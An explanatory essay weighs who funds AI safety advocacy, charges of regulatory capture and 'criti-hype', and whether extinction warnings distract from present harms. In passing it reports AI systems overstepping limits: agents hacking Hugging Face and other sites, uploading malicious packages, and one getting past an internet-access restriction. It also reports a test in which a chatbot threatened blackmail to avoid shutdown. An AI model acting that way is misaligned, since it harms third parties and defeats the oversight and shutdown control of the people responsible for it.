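The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250 million. If that estimate is right, one of the field's three biggest funders will depend on the value of a company that the field wants to restrain.

Critics have also published much larger figures. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* warns of a political network centred on Coefficient Giving. According to the *New York Post*'s summary, the network has spent $5.9 billion, and donors have publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The pledges make up 86% of the headline figure and include the promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. If the $5.9 billion includes Coefficient's grants for malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animals,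 it can't all have gone to AI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *Post*'s account "deceptive even for them", which seems fair, since the newspaper presented these sums as what "doomers" were spending.

Coefficient's comparisons also need checking. In 2025 it argued that AI safety was underfunded because philanthropists had given about 20 times as much to fight climate change, $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the $168 million the field's dominant funder reports for that year. The comparison presumably uses a broader definition of AI safety.

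### Policy fellows in Washington

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows got their posts through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. American law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, do the same.

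The think tanks received far more. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University got $97 million in two grants, and the RAND Corporation got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed other policy groups a plan to license advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document wasn't final and that its rules prevent donors from influencing its findings.

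Horizon said it doesn't pursue particular policies, place fellows in particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they needn't hold any particular worldview. So Horizon's denial may be literally true, but the programme was at least advertising for people who already cared about its funder's subject. The senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, and one added that its fellow worked mostly on biosecurity.

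David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. This is a modest request that Horizon should easily meet, since it lists its fellows online. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted fellows to avoid issues in which their funders have an interest. Applied strictly, his rule would exclude most experts anyone might want to fund, but his worry was reasonable because Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz said that any profit would go back into his philanthropic work.

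Politico has strong evidence of access but weaker evidence of effect. The best example of effect is Senator Mitt Romney's statement that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", though "underscored" suggests he was already frightened. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that the funded network was skewing how policymakers discuss the subject. Researchers could check this by comparing the bills and questions of offices with and without fellows, before and after the fellows arrived. They would need to allow for the possibility that senators already worried about AI are the ones who ask for fellows.

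### Creators and their sponsors

For years the donors mostly tried to persuade elites. More recently, AI safety groups have started to pay people with large audiences on YouTube and TikTok. The *Washington Post* investigated this in an April 2026 article, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme the year before, and its application form mentioned a planned $100,000 a month.

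ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays for individual videos. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored reached 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says that the public knows too little about the danger and that people now get their information from creators.

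The host of that sponsored episode, Hank Green, doesn't share the fear. He told the *Post* that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype, without sponsorship. His case shows that a paid message can be far from what its presenter believes, so a count of videos would wrongly include him among creators who fear extinction.

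Another programme, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, requires its fellows to devote 60% of the content they make over eight weeks to AI's impact on society. The requirement is loose, since a video about automation at work would satisfy it. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks about AI mainly in relation to jobs, to an audience that is about 70% women. The fellowship could therefore reach people who seldom hear from the men quoted in most news stories, but she may not talk to them about extinction.

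The *Post* also reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had a flop with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from Anthropic's research paper, and the video got 10 million views. This is a clearer example of exaggeration than anything in the grant totals, because the title makes an artificial test sound like a crime. The exaggeration also didn't depend on a donor, since YouTube rewards alarming titles whoever pays for the video.

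Paid videos still draw small audiences compared with unpaid content. Coxon's thread about leaving Anthropic had nearly 90 times as many views as ControlAI's collaboration, which had 1.6 million. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because X counts a view even when someone only scrolls past a post. Even allowing generously for that, sponsorship can't account for most of the attention the subject received in September 2026.

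### Tarbell's grants to journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time* and *The Verge*, and funds single stories by other journalists. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists among Tarbell's donors Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the grants programme run by Scott Alexander's blog. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which has criticised its funders' movement in an article on the insularity of AI safety.

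In the autumn of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about the reporting, and that NBC quietly added a disclosure.

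OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers from the start that an organisation in the story had helped to pay the reporter. But nobody showed that the story was false. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving said it has no part in decisions about coverage.

Tarbell's rules give newsrooms editorial control. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, neither Tarbell nor its donors control what fellows write, and Tarbell chooses applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". A panel of judges scores proposals for Tarbell's grants, staff don't see the funded stories before publication, and each published story names Tarbell as a supporter.

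Those last rules come from a hostile source, The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a 2026 article that calls the grants an influence operation. It puts the average payment at more than $7,600 a story and the highest at $20,000. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a profile on a donation website, gives a range of $1,000 to $15,000, so the maximum may have risen. Either figure would be generous for a short news report but not extravagant for an investigation that takes months.

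The Dossier opens by quoting the line that tells readers Tarbell paid, yet it claims they have "no way of knowing" that a donor's money helped fund a story. The claim is partly right, because the line doesn't name Tarbell's own donors. Its better argument is that a funder can influence the news by choosing which proposals to pay for. Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. A rule against interfering with the text doesn't address this argument, and a preference for certain subjects could influence the news even if every judge were fair.

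Tani notes that Tarbell fellows have written stories positive about AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a viewpoint. His own outlet, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and published none of that person's work. The Dossier would be right if Tarbell turned down good proposals about the benefits of AI while funding weak ones about its dangers. Tarbell could help settle the matter by publishing summaries of the proposals it rejects.

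### The industry's political money

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American committees that can raise unlimited sums to campaign for or against candidates. The *Post* describes super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. Sacks has since started one. The best-known super PAC, Leading the Future, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to it, began a $10 million advertising campaign that November. The group's director, Nathan Leamer, complains of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

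The other side also has political money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The table uses calendar years. Coefficient Giving and Leading the Future reported their own figures, and those for the other grantmakers are estimates from the funder bulletin. The last row shows money raised, which the committee may not have spent in the same year.

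| Payer | What the money is for | 2025 | 2026, expected or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | All its AI safety work | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, technical part only | Research on making AI safe | $157 million | No separate figure |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety grants | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly grants to reduce existential risk from AI | $35 million | $30 million |
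| OpenAI Foundation | AI safety grants | None | $250 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Digital media programme only | Began during the year | $1.2 million at the planned monthly rate |
| Leading the Future | Elections and advocacy | $125 million | No full-year total yet |

Coefficient alone committed nearly three times as much in 2025 as the super PAC Leading the Future raised. Most of Coefficient's money didn't pay for appeals to voters, which weakens any claim that the donors outspend the industry. The Future of Life Institute's creator programme costs about 1% a year of what the super PAC raised, but that comparison understates the safety side's spending because it leaves out advocacy by other safety groups and the rest of the institute's own publicity.

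Both comparisons also omit product advertising. AI companies pay creators to promote chatbots and coding tools, which may improve viewers' opinion of AI even if the creators never mention regulation. The companies rarely publish what they spend on this, so nobody can say with confidence which side spends more to shape public opinion of AI.

### Whether the money changed public opinion

As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The figures match an Ipsos survey in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which found similar levels of agreement in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) to those in the United States. American donors may have had some influence in those countries too, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of similar opinions in all three.

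The worries people report also fit Sacks's explanation badly. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that existential risk ranked lowest among the public's concerns about AI, below lost jobs and the effect on human relationships. If donors had manufactured the distrust, the danger they pay to publicise would probably rank near the top. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made much the same point to Roytburg.

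The money may still have helped keep extinction on the agenda of policymakers, on whom the donors concentrated for a decade. This claim is much smaller than Sacks's, but Politico's findings support it fairly well.

### Whether belief or money came first

Money could have caused a person's first warning only if it arrived before that warning. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015 and made it a priority in 2016. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in February 2015.

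Yudkowsky had been warning for longer, but he also had earlier donors, so the date of Open Philanthropy's first grant doesn't show whether funding led to his warnings. His institute began in 2000, when he still wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. He came to fear that one might kill everyone after donors were already paying him to work towards it, so it seems unlikely that their money caused the fear.

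Weiss-Blatt's own Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, contains some of the best evidence on when the movement's leaders began to care about existential risk. She argues that they cared about it from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. In 2011, before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed, one influential member advised talking publicly about lives saved and letting "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of the movement mattered only as a way to draw people into "the actual plot". In 2015 Alexander said that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

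These quotations support her accusation that some leaders misled newcomers about their priorities. They also count against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money created the leaders' beliefs, since several held them years before it funded any work on AI. The charge that they were manufacturing a public panic is also odd, because they were advising one another to keep quiet at the time.

Many later recruits, by contrast, joined to help the poor and changed their priorities after spending time in the movement, according to its 2017 survey. Sam Hilton, who had worked as a community builder in the movement, felt uncomfortable because his careers adviser seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him towards AI. By then donors were paying for the advice, the courses and many of the jobs. A recruit could sincerely believe in AI risk and still have come to that belief because donors funded the people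 who persuaded them.

Grants can also fund coordination. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute gave Tristan Harris's Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. This is good evidence that some advocates try to sound alike, and listeners should be less impressed when they do. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before the center organised the extinction statement. That money probably helped the statement reach newspapers around the world, but it doesn't explain why Hinton agreed with it.

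Some people who warn of existential risk have hardly any money. Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area, believes that AI will kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt describes it as a loosely organised group of volunteers without the donors who support the rest of the movement. One of its two central organisers had worked delivering meals and had stayed in a homeless shelter for four months. Nobody was paying the group's members to warn about AI, though they may have learned the argument from people whom donors paid.

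Researchers could test how far funded programmes change people's minds. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient supports, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work in the field. Applicants to such a programme are usually worried about AI already, so these figures don't show that it persuaded them. A fair test would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, and ask both groups about the danger a few years later. If both were equally worried, the programme would have helped its alumni find work in the field without changing their views on the danger.

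## Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

Donors pay to spread the warning about AI, but an AI company might make money from it. Gebru made this accusation on *Democracy Now!* on 1 October 2026, two days after Trump and several technology executives had signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports her view that Musk, Altman and Amodei advertise their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She thinks they are also lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody will hold them responsible under the laws that already exist. A company could profit in at least three ways:

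- Through advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful, and investors want a share of it.
- Through regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage, typically by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.
- Through deflection, because people who are thinking about a future disaster may not hold the company responsible for the harm its products do now.

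Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on audits. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the audits, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

Gebru calls the arrangement regulatory capture, which is fair insofar as the companies would be writing their own rules, but voluntary standards don't keep anyone out of the market. A critic has to say whether a company wants strict rules that its rivals can't afford to follow or weak rules that it can ignore, because evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

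### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mostly criticizing academics and journalists who believed technology companies' boasts and turned them into warnings. Someone who claims that a social network can control its users' minds, for example, makes its advertising sound effective. People now also use the word for companies' warnings about their own products. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, introduces technological doom as something people tell you "when they're selling something".

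Richard Seymour applies the idea to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt their good faith, although days earlier he dismissed such talk on X as a "PR game". The article's argument is more plausible, since a sincere employee can be excellent publicity. Seymour thinks the warnings also justify the race, on the grounds that less careful people will build the technology if conscientious people don't.

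A warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates, and Seymour argues that these warnings do. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his account, researchers talk about its "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, then start treating those goals as real and capable of producing others, such as self-preservation. He is right that a useful description doesn't prove that the model wants anything. But a system can do harm without wanting anything, as when a thermostat with a broken sensor heats an empty house until the fuel runs out. Safety depends on whether AI systems will behave as if they had dangerous goals, and his argument doesn't settle that.

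Seymour also thinks the press misread the attack on Hugging Face. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), a summary of his article, explains that OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their safety restrictions for the test, so he thinks the programs did what their makers had set them up to do. Leigh Phillips, who answers the criti-hype charge from the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), points out that the agents had explicit instructions not to access the web. The loosened restrictions make the attack less surprising, but they don't show that OpenAI intended it.

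His best example of hype is OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. He says that the company's thousands of agents built on two mathematicians' results and that the work had not been peer reviewed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, still considered the problem open. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru likewise accuses OpenAI of using difficult mathematics to impress the public, investors and reporters.

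If so, a company can advertise its power without mentioning extinction. Gebru also complains that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter. Sanders's latest plan is to ban superintelligence permanently, which no company would want its advertising to cause.

### Baptists, bootleggers and weavers

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 by Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, set out the standard model of how moral campaigners and businesses end up supporting the same rule. Lee explains the title in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Bootleggers wanted a ban on legal Sunday alcohol sales because those sales competed with their illegal moonshine, but their financial interest might not have persuaded any legislature. Baptists wanted the same ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, so politicians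 could pass it on moral grounds while the bootleggers profited.

The bootleggers and Baptists don't need to conspire or even like each other, and the model doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about drink. Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that economists have since applied the model to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes his view that industry wants regulators to protect it "from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs".

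Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He also suspects that some of the Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI.

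The comparison is imperfect because bootleggers routinely broke the law and the Sunday ban cost them nothing, whereas an AI company that supports a safety law would usually have to obey it. Yandle mentions a better precedent, the medieval London weavers who gained protection from a Magna Carta provision on woven cloth. The weavers had to meet that standard themselves, so it could help them only if others found it harder to meet. Likewise, anyone who accuses an AI company of capture should be able to name a rule that would cost the company less than its competitors.

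### The charge from the left

Critics on the left usually describe talk of extinction as deflection or advertising. Kayser-Bril's comparison with the tobacco industry is a charge of deflection. He notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that the industry had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they planned this at a secret meeting.

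This order of events is suggestive, but the European Union still adopted its AI Act in 2024, with rules on discrimination and surveillance as well as extra duties for the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission did not formally propose delaying parts of it until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

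He also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe, and he regards the AI companies' strategy as radically new. Its novelty could equally be a reason to doubt that it is a strategy, because if frightening people about one's own product were good business, some other industry would probably have tried it.

The charge that warnings of extinction serve as advertising goes back at least to 2023, when New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggested that Musk and Bankman-Fried were polishing their image as futurist gurus, though it accepted that they might be sincere. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* offers more specific evidence. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on five categories of existential risk from AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30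 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine says this was "not coincidental" and calls the essay a pitch deck.

Investors seldom decide on an investment that large in 17 days. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in early January, before the essay came out, that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $350 billion. Large investments can also follow cheerful essays. In September 2024 Altman published "The Intelligence Age", which doesn't mention extinction, and nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Investors presumably cared more about both companies' growth than about the essays.

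Some critics of the industry think that calling extinction warnings hype does more harm than good. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they call dangerously inadequate for understanding the industry. Phillips grants that the suspicion seems reasonable after the hype about cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, but he reminds readers that the wolf was real in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

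### The charge from the right and from investors

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company sold its models to many start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He added that it had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's new safety law.

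Sacks and Andreessen also have interests at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that would have to pay to comply with any rules that applied to them, and it helps fund a super PAC that campaigns on AI. Their charge could still be right despite these interests, as could Anthropic's warnings despite its revenue.

Conservatives revived the complaint after Coxon resigned. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) objects that the media presented him as "a kind of Good Samaritan" although he wants governments to regulate AI and slow it down. That is mainly an objection to regulation, and its strength doesn't depend on whether any company stands to gain.

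Sara Hooker, who co-founded the smaller AI company Adaption, makes a subtler version of the capture charge. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she says that talk of slowing down is also about "who gets to dictate who slows down", and that a group of large companies expects everyone else to accept its pace. A government-enforced agreement among the leading companies to slow down might well preserve their lead. Hooker's company could lose from such a deal, but her point is sound, and anyone who designs a slowdown should have an answer to it.

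### Warnings without products, and executives who don't warn

The warnings are older than most of the companies said to profit from them. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) describes the months he spent just over a decade ago with Bostrom's circle and other worried people in Oxford, London and San Francisco. AI had hardly any presence in ordinary life then, but they were already making essentially the argument that Coxon makes now. O'Connell's account is useful evidence because he didn't believe them and so has no reason to flatter them.

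This is good evidence that nobody invented the argument to sell chatbots, but companies may still have used it to raise money. Altman was already joking in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He could have been sincerely afraid and still have seen a business opportunity.

A second reply is that many executives with just as much to gain have dismissed the danger, which would be surprising if talk of extinction sold AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, perhaps the greatest beneficiary of the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven.

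The reply is weaker than it looks, because these companies already made enormous profits from chips, software, shopping and advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that a future product would be very valuable, so they had more to gain from talk of its power. But if this was why they warned of extinction, Altman should have kept doing so while he was raising money. Instead, he said in late 2023 that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct.

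Meta has moved in the opposite direction. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence. Wang may have changed Meta's position because the evidence changed, particularly after one of its own systems hacked another company. But Meta is also now trying to sell frontier models, so a critic could say that the warning is a way to advertise them.

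### What each explanation predicts

Almost any statement by the companies fits more than one motive, so their actions are better evidence. Each explanation predicts somewhat different conduct, and so does sincere fear.

| Explanation | Companies should | It would count against this if they |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Publicise frightening incidents and keep selling | Hid incidents, or withheld products at a real cost |
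| Capture | Support binding rules that burden smaller rivals most | Opposed binding rules, or supported exemptions for small firms |
| Deflection | Welcome rules on future catastrophes and resist liability for present harm | Fought the rules on catastrophes too |
| Sincere fear | Accept losses in order to reduce the danger | Dropped costly commitments and raced ahead |

### Incidents

OpenAI's response to its agents' hacks suggests that it doesn't see danger as good advertising. It learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, as Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says that OpenAI acknowledged an attack on a German wiki under pressure, after Reuters had broken the story. When researchers found that its agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code repository,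 OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". It also hadn't confirmed attacks that researchers alleged on more than two dozen other sites.

OpenAI behaved like an embarrassed company, which counts against a simple version of the advertising charge. A critic can argue more plausibly that a vague danger from a future superintelligence makes the company sound brilliant, while a recent break-in makes it sound careless and may lead to a lawsuit. A company trying to deflect attention from present problems would also talk freely about future dangers and reluctantly about current ones.

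Lennard finds the timing of the executives' warnings in September 2026 suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But Coxon set off that round of warnings, and the summer's hacks had given everyone a reason to talk about losing control. Lennard also notes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest bout of doom. Share prices fall for many reasons, but a fall is not what companies would hope for if the warnings were meant as advertising.

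Talk of extinction hasn't protected AI companies from every claim about present harm. Anthropic settled a class action by authors for $1.5 billion. Public warnings may even make lawsuits more dangerous for the companies, since someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. An executive who has warned for years that his product might kill people can't easily argue that such harm was unforeseeable. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert quoted in Prospect, fears that if rules are built around a "future fantasy", we will "lose sight of where the real power lies". Researchers have run experiments to test whether warnings do distract people.

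### Bills

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is the best test. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for large changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

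Three of the largest companies fought the bill, although the deflection theory implies that they should have been happy to see legislators busy with imaginary catastrophes. Their opposition fits the capture theory better than the companies' defenders usually admit, because the bill exempted nearly all small firms and so gave large ones no advantage over them. But their opposition also refutes the idea that big companies want any strict safety law they can get.

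No single explanation fits Altman's record well. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, though he said the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies. Two years later he told senators that requiring the government's approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The call followed a summer of hacks and could have been sincere, but OpenAI could also have preferred one national law to many state laws. The accord that it and others signed at the White House later that month was voluntary.

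Sacks's charge against Anthropic is easier to check. In September 2025, the company endorsed SB 53, the California law that succeeded the failed bill. The law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would do little to hurt start-ups. Anthropic already published such policies, so complying may have cost it less than it cost some large rivals, but that advantage would be modest and hardly enough to justify a strategy of frightening the country.

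### Pauses and a shelved release

Pausing costs money, so whether a company pauses should be better evidence of sincere fear than the essays its executives write. Kayser-Bril complains that none of the executives who signed the Pause letter of March 2023 paused anything. Musk set up an AI company the same month. But the letter asked all laboratories to stop together, and a signatory could think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is the best evidence against the strongest claims that the company is sincere, but it is also what one would expect of frightened people who think a less careful rival would otherwise win.

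The pauses of summer and autumn 2026 were real. In August OpenAI said it had halted part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it announced a wider pause, after an agent in training had got past a restriction on internet access. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

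Giving up a release is expensive, and the advertising theory doesn't predict it. But a purely selfish company might have done the same, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions, and another hack would have brought more lawsuits and investigations. Withholding a model can even be good publicity. Hooker recalls that Altman thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, and says this now seems quaint. OpenAI published the full model nine months after announcing it. If it releases GPT-6.1 Astra as quickly without fixing the fault, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

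### The prospectus

Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted its share prospectus to warn of existential risk whatever the executives felt about it, though critics such as Hiltzik have suggested that the warning may be a boast. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the important risks of the investment, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Amodei had written long essays about existential risk, and Hubinger had just published his own estimate of it.

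The sentence therefore provides almost no evidence of motive. It would be more revealing if Anthropic's salespeople used the same language with customers, or if executives made light of the danger in private messages. Tobacco companies' internal documents showed that the companies knew more about the harms of smoking than they admitted. No comparable documents have shown AI executives making light of the risk in private.

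### Executives, employees, academics and campaigners

The charge fits executives best, since they own large stakes in their companies, decide what the companies sell and represent them to investors and legislators. The New Republic argues that even executives are partly trapped, because investors would sue and staff would leave if they stopped. It also fairly criticises Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, as mild for someone who thinks civilisation may be in danger within a year or two.

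Employees often own shares too. More than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at once, or roughly $11 million each. Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Newport quotes this with alarm in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. Senior employees have the most to gain from the company's value and also know the most about its models, so both critics and defenders can cite Marks's remark as support.

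Some employees have put money at risk by speaking. Coxon's shares could have biased him either way, but Daniel Kokotajlo is a clearer case. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he couldn't have known it would, so self-interest can't easily explain his choice.

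Academics such as Bengio don't sell chatbots. They may gain grants, attention and invitations to testify, but so may academics who dismiss the danger. Campaigners have even less to gain from the companies' success, and the ban that protesters want on the companies' main project would put much of the companies' value at risk. In Yandle's terms, they are the Baptists. A company may still profit from what they say, as Vinsel's idea allows, but that doesn't explain why they say it.

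## Do warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms?

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, Meredith Whittaker thought he was missing the point. Whittaker, president of the nonprofit behind the messaging app Signal, had left Google in 2019 after organising colleagues against its work for the Pentagon. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she says that talk of AI wiping out humanity is "distracting us from what's real on the ground", particularly from how few corporations control the technology. A company might encourage this distraction to avoid blame, but sincere warnings could also distract people.

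Her argument relies on some steps that she leaves unstated. In full, it is roughly this:

1. The public, journalists, legislators and funders have limited attention, time and money for AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take up a substantial share of it.
3. Much of that share would otherwise have gone to present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and badly paid data work.
4. Researchers have documented those harms, whereas nobody has good evidence that AI will wipe out humanity.
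5. So the warnings leave real harms worse addressed, for the sake of a danger that may not exist.

Whittaker mostly argues for the fourth step. She told a Berlin audience that there is "no evidence A.I. is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence" (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*). She told the news site Context that researchers such as Gebru and Buolamwini had meanwhile been "piling up the receipts" on what AI systems already do to people.

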